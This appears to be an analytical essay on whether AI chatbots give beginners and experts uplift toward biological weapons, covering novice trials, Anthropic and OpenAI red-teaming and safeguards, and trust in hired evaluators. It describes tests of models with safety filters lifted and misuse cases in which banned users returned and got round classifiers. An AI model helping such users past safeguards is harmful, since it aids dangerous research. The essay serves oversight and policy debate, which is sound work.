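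These trials show that a model can improve a beginner's plan beyond what the internet alone allows, which neither RAND nor OpenAI had clearly shown. They used later models, so they can't show what the Claude of 2023 could do. Such trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. OpenAI's study didn't count, presumably because it tested an older model.

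### Beginners answering questions

The gain from a chatbot has been clearest on difficult questions and computer tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using chatbots and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had some technical training, did the longer computer tasks, each either with chatbots or with only the internet. The chatbots included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

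Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones). Even the bottom of the range is a substantial gain, though the written results come from only ten people.

One of the tests consists of troubleshooting problems in virology, similar to what Gryphon asked Claude in 2023. Beginners scored 5.1 per cent on average with the internet and 27.7 per cent with chatbots. Specialists with the internet but no chatbot scored 22.2 per cent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. In 2023 one team member had rated some of the model's troubleshooting advice at postdoctoral level, and by 2025 a beginner could get answers of roughly that standard from a chatbot. The beginners' scores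 support Gryphon's impression that the knowledge was hard to find by searching, though the test was done two years later with better models.

On several of the tests, the chatbots scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while beginners using chatbots scored 25.3 per cent. The beginners sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask for what they needed. An expert's score for a chatbot can therefore overstate how much a beginner will get from it, and such scores were all that Gryphon measured in 2023.

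The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. People with only the internet scored 58 per cent and those with chatbots 53, which is no real difference. The result is a little uncertain because the chatbots had not received the paper and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it suggests that much of a chatbot's value to a beginner is in finding the right source among thousands, and that the advantage may largely disappear when the beginner already has that source.

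### Beginners at the bench

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic procedures with or without Claude. It found no uplift, mainly because everyone did surprisingly well. The internet-only group nearly always succeeded, which left almost no room for a chatbot to improve on it, so the trial could not have shown much either way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* describes a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where staff with no bench experience attempted a routine exercise with harmless material. The researchers use "real uplift" to mean a gain in what people can do, as opposed to what they can write down.

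The trial by Hong and colleagues was far larger. Anthropic helped sponsor it through the Frontier Model Forum, though the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers randomly assigned 76 beginners to the internet and 77 to the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants came in for four hours a day for eight weeks. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff measured the samples with laboratory instruments without knowing which group each came from, so the result depended much less on a grader's opinion than in the planning trials.

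The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Five did so with only the internet (6.6 per cent) and four with chatbots (5.2 per cent). The chatbot group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent range from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted the results. Their forecasts of 12 and 27 per cent were lower but still much too high. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, about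 nine people would have finished with them, compared with five without, and the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

There are signs that the trial missed an effect of the chatbot. Growing cells was the only task at which many people succeeded, and 69 per cent of the chatbot group did so, compared with 55 per cent of the comparison group (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This is the best evidence from any of the trials for Anthropic's 2023 claim about speed, although it concerns a single task.

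Hong and colleagues also counted how many people in each group reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

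A gain like that can leave no visible difference in the final results. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner passes each one 60 per cent of the time with the internet and 65 per cent with a chatbot. About 8 per cent of beginners will finish the whole project with the internet and 12 per cent with the chatbot. That is about 50 per cent more, but in groups of 77 it means nine people instead of six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

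But the participants' own experience is evidence against a large hidden effect. Over the eight weeks, those with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were missing out. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. In the task that required the most analysis, the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. The chatbot group placed its first orders sooner but was about as likely as the other group to order the right things.

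Of these trials, this one casts the most doubt on the 2023 findings. Gryphon had inferred from good troubleshooting answers that a model could help someone with limited training through difficult procedures. Two years later, much better models gave beginners at best a modest advantage in laboratory work. The trial may even overstate how useful chatbots would be to an attacker, because the laboratory came fully equipped and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one working process.

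### How far one outcome predicts another

With the models of mid-2025, beginners' accuracy on questions more than tripled and their scores for written plans rose about two and a half times, while the share who completed the core laboratory tasks hardly changed. The trials used different people, tasks and scoring, so the exact ratios aren't comparable. But it makes sense that the gain was largest for questions and smallest for laboratory work. A chatbot can supply almost all of an answer to a question, whereas a plan also has to fit together, and laboratory work depends on noticing what is going wrong and doing things correctly by hand.

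Answering questions well is therefore weak evidence that a model can help with laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because such tests could reveal only a limited amount. It also concluded that physical trials were probably necessary to answer the most sceptical critics. The 2023 exercise was a question-answering test, although experts wrote the questions and the questions covered the whole pathway.

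If an old model helped people, a newer and more capable one will probably help at least as much, unless better safeguards prevent it, but a finding that an old model did not help is weak evidence about its successors. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from that June. In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on standard biology tests, and Epoch AI found that later models clearly outscored experts on most of them. Results can change within months. In Anthropic's planning trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, and Opus 4, released about three months later, had 2.53 when graded by the same updated standard.

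Even the trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours of training in how to question them. The researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. One of the main difficulties they recorded was wrong answers in the analytical work, which better models could reduce even if users' hands-on skills did not improve. The way people use models is also changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that carry out some computer-based design work themselves, whereas a chatbot would only advise a person on how to do it. A beginner's difficulty in asking the right question matters less if the agent needs only a goal.

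Most of these trials also tested beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial by Hong and colleagues, argues that help to experts matters more for the worst risks and will come first. That is plausible, because experts can spot wrong answers and already have the manual skill that the beginners lacked. OpenAI's experts did gain more than its students, though the experts used a less restricted model. None of these trials tested whether a chatbot helps experienced scientists do lab work outside their training, although Casagrande had said in 2023 that models could help them with such subjects.

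## Whether the two-to-three-year forecast came true

Amodei spoke to the subcommittee on 25 July 2023, so his two-to-three-year forecast pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial used models from the very start of that period. Developers released more capable models before it ended, and Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of what biologists could do with one of them.

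### What would count as coming true

Fox News quoted Amodei as warning that AI might well come to supply "all the missing pieces" and so let "many more actors" mount large biological attacks. He forecast that models would know whatever an attacker lacks and that a model without safeguards would make many more people capable of an attack. He did not forecast that anyone would carry one out, and his written testimony made the danger depend on a lack of safeguards. Developers did add safeguards, so only tests of models without them can show whether the forecast came true.

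The forecast was also only a probability, which Amodei had told Patel might be 50-50. The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A sceptic who had said 5 per cent would score 0.0025 if the models fell short and about 0.90 if they didn't. The state of the models in July 2026 therefore affects the score of anyone who dismissed the danger, or was certain of it, much more than it affects Amodei's.

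### Anthropic's judgements before the window opened

In March 2025 Anthropic judged that its models had not yet reached the point of substantially raising national security risks, but it saw "early warning" signs. Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below leading experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. Some experts who red-teamed the newest model found that its knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work had improved, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a novice through key practical steps, and listed equipment, physical constraints and human expertise among the remaining barriers.

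Two months later the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It was the first model to get them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has to apply the stricter standard unless it can show that a model is far enough below a danger threshold. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

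A rule like this applies stricter protections unless a model is shown to be safe. That is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it makes the decision to apply them weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose 20 of every 100 models could really help an attacker, and the tests clear 40 of the 80 harmless models and none of the 20 dangerous ones. The remaining 60 models would get the stricter protections, but only 20 of them would be dangerous.

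The decision is still some evidence that the forecast came true, because the tests could have had the opposite result. Anthropic had considered the same step for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided it wasn't required. Anthropic had good reason to decide differently for Opus 4, which helped beginners considerably more in the planning trials than Sonnet 3.7 had.

In keeping with the 2023 experts' reasoning, Anthropic designed the new classifiers to block long sequences of help with a weapon, not every fact that anyone could look up. The classifiers check both what the user types and what the model writes. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, because a thief would have to copy a very large file.

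### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, eight days before the window opened. It released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The label means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product to receive it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states, however, that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

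OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model seemed only slightly better than the last, and OpenAI worried that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking alarming. This is a good argument for comparing each model with a fixed threshold as well as with its predecessor. It doesn't show whether any model had crossed the threshold, or which one crossed it first.

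Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse their requests, and they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. Its advice was close to a subject expert's, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience and were moving into a new field. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set even a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

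The written tests were also inconclusive. On long questions that OpenAI had designed with Gryphon, ChatGPT Agent scored above 20 per cent in every category, which is far from mastery. On another test, which asked it to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. Specialists from the company Signature Science found that it could summarise published work on new threats effectively but added little to existing resources when they tried to design one.

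OpenAI later classified GPT-5 the same way and repeated the qualification almost word for word. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) omitted the qualification and presented the precaution as a finding, although the article said only that the model might raise the risk. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence.

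When the forecast's two-to-three-year window began, neither company had shown that its model could do what Amodei had described, but both said they could no longer confidently rule it out.

### What Anthropic found in June 2026

The best evidence from within the forecast period came on 9 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the period ended, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair compared the underlying model with two thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The other is the ability to replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team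 would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed the threshold for known weapons, and it treated the model as if it did. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

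Its strongest evidence came from an exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with a language model specialist and worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the plant disease teams, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

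Anthropic suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. That may be right, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is harder to reconcile with a large advantage for specialists. No team did the task without AI, so the estimate of working days is the graders' opinion.

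A second exercise came closer to the forecast. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced chatbot user, used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in obtaining and producing what the plan required. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The reviewers of Anthropic's wider red teaming also complained that the model preferred complicated designs to simple ones, was too optimistic, and sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. Some of its errors would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them.

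These serious faults count against the forecast's phrase "all the missing pieces", and they resemble those Casagrande described in 2023, when models mixed accurate answers with invented ones. But the models' knowledge had clearly improved. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on a virology test that includes images, while experts had averaged 22 per cent. Its answers could still be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. Anthropic said it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release.

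Anthropic may never establish exactly when a model crossed the threshold for known weapons. It has said that once it has protections in place for a danger, it may examine less closely whether a model poses that danger, because its overall view of the risk no longer depends on the answer. In an outside review of the assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observed that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help with known weapons and now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. This is a reasonable use of scarce testing time, but it leaves no firm answer on whether Amodei's forecast came true.

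In other judgements from 2026, Anthropic thought a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. It treated the larger Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons. This wording was firmer than a few months earlier, when Anthropic had only "treated" Mythos 5 as if it could.

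### The biology safeguards on Fable 5

The June release also changed what ordinary customers could ask. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-funded groups might want help with very risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. As an example, it described a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos 5 outperformed specialized protein AI models at this step without special training for it, and the same skill could be dangerous if misused.

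Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too broad, but said it had accepted this to release Fable 5 sooner and hoped to narrow them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of affected questions sometimes "comically" broad.

Anthropic sells to scientists, and the restriction gave them a worse model, which suggests that the company took the risk seriously. But the restriction is poor evidence of how large the risk was, because a company that is short of time and unsure where the dangerous questions begin will block too much whether the danger is moderate or severe. The company has remained cautious, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents a newer model that it provides only to vetted organisations, because the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity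 could do harm as well as good.

The safeguards also affect how to read the forecast, because Amodei was warning about a world without them. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with its protections in place, as "low but still not negligible". If that is right, the precautions he asked for may have prevented part of what he feared. But Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected abilities of Mythos 5 if it tried hard, for example by stealing the model, although it didn't believe that states were making this a priority. A company's safeguards also don't cover open models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out.

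### The September 2026 report on misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic published its first cases of customers whose biological research worried it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from a period that ended in August. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved toxins. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they had hidden their locations. Several had links to state programmes. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not assert that anyone had intended harm, since the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

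The Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Fox Business was more careful in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, which described research that could help develop such weapons.

Even "blocked" is only partly accurate. The classifiers stopped the request that led Anthropic to the first case, but the people behind it returned within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit the group's research documents. In the second case, the classifiers limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data. In the third, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The work on toxins was largely unhindered because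 Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds.

The cases are good evidence that trained scientists in sensitive fields want to use these models and will break the rules to do so, but much weaker evidence for the forecast. Amodei had warned of "many more actors", meaning people who could not have mounted an attack before, but these researchers already had training and, in some cases, laboratories. None of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of the "imminence" of biological threats that Claude was making worse.

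In the same report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had clearly been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This doesn't mean the ASL-3 decision was a mistake, because the protections on Opus 4 were mainly meant to stop it from helping novices. Anthropic added the concern about experts in 2026.

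### Why the lack of an attack settles little

Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack in which an AI model played a part. But one year without such an attack is almost no evidence that the warning was wrong, because these attacks are so rare that most years would pass without one whether or not AI has raised the risk. If they would happen once in 50 years on average without AI, and AI has tripled the rate, the chance of a year without one falls only from 98 per cent to 94 per cent.

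As the forecast period was ending, Axios called an AI-assisted pandemic plausible but not likely. It reported a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm by 2030 at 12 per cent with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20 per cent without them. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Because the category covers much more than biology, the researchers' estimates for biological weapons alone could be no higher than these. They also evidently expected precautions to prevent much of the harm, which makes the absence of an attack even harder to interpret.

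### How well the forecast has held up

Brent and McKelvey argued in December 2025, halfway through the window, that existing models already increased the risk. They thought developers were underestimating the danger by relying on inadequate tests and assuming that a lack of tacit knowledge would hold attackers back. If they are right, Amodei's forecast came true early.

Amodei has been less definite. In June 2026, a month before the three years in his forecast ended, he signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other executives. This is apparently the letter Senator Ossoff quoted, in which the signatories described a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers would erode. They would presumably have said so if they believed the barriers had already gone.

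People who think physical barriers are still the main obstacle can point to several of the developers' own findings. The specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent thought beginners would still need laboratory skill. The teams that planned attacks with Mythos 5 got the least help with the most physical stages. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with chatbots were no more likely than those without them to finish the core laboratory tasks. Anthropic argued in September 2025 that the physical barriers are themselves getting lower, because DNA synthesis is cheaper, kits are standardised and ordinary laboratory equipment is easier to get. This is true of ordinary laboratory work, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's former weapons scientists also failed for other reasons, including secrecy and difficulty making all the parts work together.

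Taken literally, the forecast had not come true by June 2026. A model that could fill in all the missing pieces should have allowed at least one of five capable teams to write a plan without a critical gap, but none of them did. Read more loosely, it was still much closer to the truth than a forecast that models would stay unreliable novelties, because models by then supplied most of the scarce knowledge that Gryphon had asked about in 2023, often at the level of a specialist.

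By mid-2026, an unprotected model would probably have materially helped a well-funded group with trained scientists. This conclusion rests mainly on the assessment of Anthropic, which was judging a forecast made by its own chief executive. But OpenAI's experts had seen the same pattern a year earlier, with people who already had laboratory experience gaining the most. Anthropic suspected that a model would also materially help someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience, but had not demonstrated it. No published laboratory trial had tested beginners with a model as capable as Mythos 5. The forecast's reference to "many more actors" depends mostly on these people, because they far outnumber trained virologists.

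## How far outsiders can rely on findings from hired experts

Almost everything the public knows about how Claude answered biology questions in 2023 comes from Anthropic, which made the model, or from Gryphon, which Anthropic hired. Apparently nobody independent of both companies has seen the full results and published an opinion of them. Even if everyone involved was honest, a reader may still want to know how strictly the experts graded the answers and what the two companies left out.

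### The public and private record

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | More than 150 hours over about six months | How many people took part and how they divided the hours |
| General method | Agreed threat models, several dozen questions asked at least ten times each, and a comparison with simulated earlier versions | The wording of the questions and the rules for marking answers |
| Broad findings | Accurate expert-level answers, infrequent in most areas and frequent in others | Scores, transcripts and any full report |
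| Model | A version of Claude, tested without the public monitoring tools | Exactly which version or versions |
| Contract | Anthropic approached Gryphon and hired it | The fee, and who could approve or block publication |
| Gryphon's account | Casagrande's written statement of December 2023 | Whatever he had to leave out |

Semafor reported in November 2023 that Anthropic had declined to comment further on the findings. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says only that the company had "contracted with a third party" to test for misuse relevant to national security, without naming the firm or giving the contract's terms.

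The contract would show how freely Gryphon could speak. Outsiders could rely on its public findings much more if it was free to publish anything that wasn't dangerous than if Anthropic could veto the text. Casagrande described his statement as a summary of "what can be shared publicly", but did not explain whether that limit came from security concerns, the contract or both.

### Why the details might help an attacker

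Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive", and there are good reasons to believe this. Gryphon had aimed its questions at the critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, so the list of questions would show what an attacker most needs to learn. Publishing the score for each question could also be harmful, because a beginner's main difficulty with a chatbot is telling its correct answers from its invented ones, and the scores would show which answers to trust.

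Publishing the questions would also spoil them as a test. Once they are widely available, they may end up in a model's training text, which could inflate its score. Anthropic had noticed this problem with a popular multiple-choice exam for language models.

Anthropic shared more in private. Amodei told senators that his testimony gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and that the company had briefed government officials and people at private research institutes. These briefings warned people who could act, but they were not reviews, because the company giving a briefing decides what to show. None of the listeners published an assessment that others could examine.

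The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for the questions and answers than for summary statistics. In 2024 OpenAI published average scores from its trial of GPT-4, and in 2025 Anthropic published average scores from its own planning trials. In 2023 Anthropic could probably have released an overall success rate, the number of experts who marked each answer and how often they agreed, without identifying any of the questions. Doing so would have addressed much of 1a3orn's complaint that readers had only the company's conclusions.

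When Anthropic called for standard red-teaming methods in June 2024, developers were still debating whether to share their findings. Sharing helps people understand the models, but some feared that publicizing weaknesses would only help adversaries (Fortune, 2024).

### Who chose, paid and published

Anthropic chose the experts, paid for their work, supplied the interface they used to reach the model, and wrote the main public summary. The day before the summary came out, Amodei used the findings to ask Congress for new laws. Each of these steps gives a company some influence over the result, even if nobody lies. For example, it might choose experts who are already worried, or publish a project that found something striking and quietly shelve one that didn't. If ten developers commissioned such tests and only the two with alarming results published them, the public would conclude that these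 tests always find something alarming.

Anthropic had a reason to play down Claude's dangers, because it sells Claude, and a reason to play them up, because it wanted rules for the whole industry. It is therefore hard to say which way its interests would have pushed the result. The published finding, a small risk now and a serious one in two to three years, suited both interests, because Anthropic could keep selling Claude while urging Congress to act. An honest tester would have reported the same thing if it were true, but the finding lacks the extra credibility of an admission Anthropic made against its own interests, such as judging its existing product dangerous and withdrawing it.

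Gryphon's interests were mixed as well. A contractor that embarrasses its client may lose the client, but one that finds a worrying problem may get more work on it, as Gryphon did. Anthropic hired the firm again for its wider study of misuse, and by December 2023 Gryphon was helping several developers build tests. Casagrande told the forum that he was glad the companies had engaged his firm.

There is some reason to trust Gryphon's findings. Its main customer was the federal government, so its reputation there was probably worth more to it than any one contract with an AI company. It also worked on the RAND and OpenAI trials, which found no significant uplift, and a firm intent on exaggerating the danger would have been a poor fit for that work.

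### What Casagrande's statement adds

Casagrande's statement is the best evidence outside Anthropic's own publications. He gave it under his own name to a Senate forum, where a false claim could have ended his long career in biosecurity. He described model mistakes that Anthropic had little reason to publicize, but he still supported the company's main finding.

However, Casagrande and Anthropic were describing the same project. If the experts marked too generously, both accounts are wrong in the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that the marking was accurate. Casagrande also wrote about "frontier LLMs" in general, and his firm was working with several developers, so readers can't be sure that all his results concern Claude.

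His claim about the RAND trial shows why outsiders need the data. Without RAND's published scores, readers wouldn't know that the claim didn't match the final figures. Nobody can do the same check on what he wrote about Claude.

### Four difficulties Anthropic described

In October 2023, Anthropic listed four difficulties with red teaming for national security. All of them make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

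Judging the complicated scenarios takes expert, very sensitive knowledge and a realistic idea of how someone would try to cause harm. Few people have both, so a developer seeking an independent second opinion may find that most qualified people already work for it, a rival or the government.

Expert red teaming has no standard procedure. Two teams could each probe the same model for 150 hours and reach different conclusions because one was better at getting answers out of it. Nobody can therefore tell whether a worrying result reflects the model or the testers, or whether one company's model is safer than another's.

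Anthropic found that some of the work needed testers with security clearances, who may not be free to discuss what they learn outside classified settings. The testers could then know more about a model's dangers than the company that has to fix them. A developer who hears only that the model did something alarming in one area of biology must either guess what to fix or block the whole area, which would frustrate legitimate scientists.

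The law is also uncertain. Governments restrict the spread of some technical information, and a model might produce such information during a test, which Anthropic thought could have legal consequences. Anthropic asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for companies that test their models with governments and outside organisations to make them safer, and suggested that this could include an agreed way to share sensitive findings.

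Independent audits also take up the developer's staff time. Anthropic had expected its audit by the Alignment Research Center to be straightforward, but the auditors needed so much scientific and engineering help that Anthropic had to assign staff to it full-time, which left fewer people for its own tests.

### A cleared reviewer who publishes only a verdict

One way to keep the details secret and still have them checked independently is to let a trusted person see everything and report back. For example, in late 2023 a government biologist with the right clearance could have read all the questions, answers and scores, then published a single sentence stating that Anthropic's summary was accurate.

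The public would have learned something useful, because someone with no financial interest in Anthropic would have compared the summary with the evidence and found no serious exaggeration. But they still wouldn't have known how often the model was right, how strictly its answers were marked, or whether the reviewer had hesitated.

Readers might also misunderstand what the reviewer had confirmed. "Accurate" could mean that Claude gave the answers Anthropic reported, which the reviewer could check against the records. Many readers would take it to mean that Claude made attackers more dangerous. Even a reviewer with clearance could not have confirmed that in 2023, because Anthropic had not yet compared Claude with a search engine.

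How much the sentence is worth depends on how readily the reviewer says yes. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the private results do and don't support the summary. If the reviewer would approve 90 per cent of sound summaries and 20 per cent of unsound ones, the reader's confidence should rise from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the reviewer is lenient and would approve 60 per cent of the unsound ones, the same sentence raises the reader's confidence only to 60 per cent. Readers can't tell how lenient a reviewer is from a verdict alone. They could learn that from the reviewer's reasons or from a long record of verdicts, particularly ones that went against developers.

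A 2026 review shows how much an expert's reasons can change the way outsiders understand its verdict. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI systems automating research, with access to material Anthropic had not published. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and if it had published only that verdict, it would have appeared to endorse the report.

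METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no when summarising a survey about use of the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. The review did not cover biology, where reasons may be harder to publish safely, but a reviewer could disclose an error in counting survey answers in any subject.

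### Anthropic's call for impartial testers

Anthropic never claimed that its own arrangement was good enough. In July 2023 it wrote that it was very important to set up new, impartial third parties that could run national security tests and protect sensitive information. Amodei told senators that it would be natural for such groups and the government to take the lead.

In a June 2026 policy framework, three years after the red teaming, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" but conceded that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. It proposed a law requiring the largest developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. The reviews would cover four dangers, including biological weapons.

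The framework also addresses the risk that a developer that picks its own evaluator may look for a lenient one, which Anthropic called "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, among other things, and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators could be paid by a common industry fund or by the government. Under those rules, an evaluator with bad news for a developer would have much less to lose than Gryphon had in 2023. Someone would still have to decide which evaluators were good, and few people outside the companies and the government would be qualified to judge.

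### External review under the 2026 policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes some of these ideas. It describes how outsiders should review the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic calls such review an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

Anthropic's rules for choosing a reviewer are far stricter than anything it disclosed in 2023. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't be relatives or partners of anyone who works there. The same applies to their superiors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's oversight structure, must approve the choice.

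Anthropic also says that reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. Gryphon might have met that standard because of its government work. But it had helped design the 2023 tests, so it would have been reviewing its own work.

Under the policy, at least one reviewer must see each section of the report, with nothing removed except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering the reviewers' questions. The policy doesn't promise reviewers a chance to test the model, which the June framework would, so they have to rely more on tests that Anthropic chose and described.

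The policy improves on 2023 most in its terms for publication. Anthropic asks reviewers for a public report within 30 days, covering the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers may not reveal confidential or national security information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. If Anthropic had made a comparable promise in 2023, readers would have known whether Gryphon chose to stay silent on a point.

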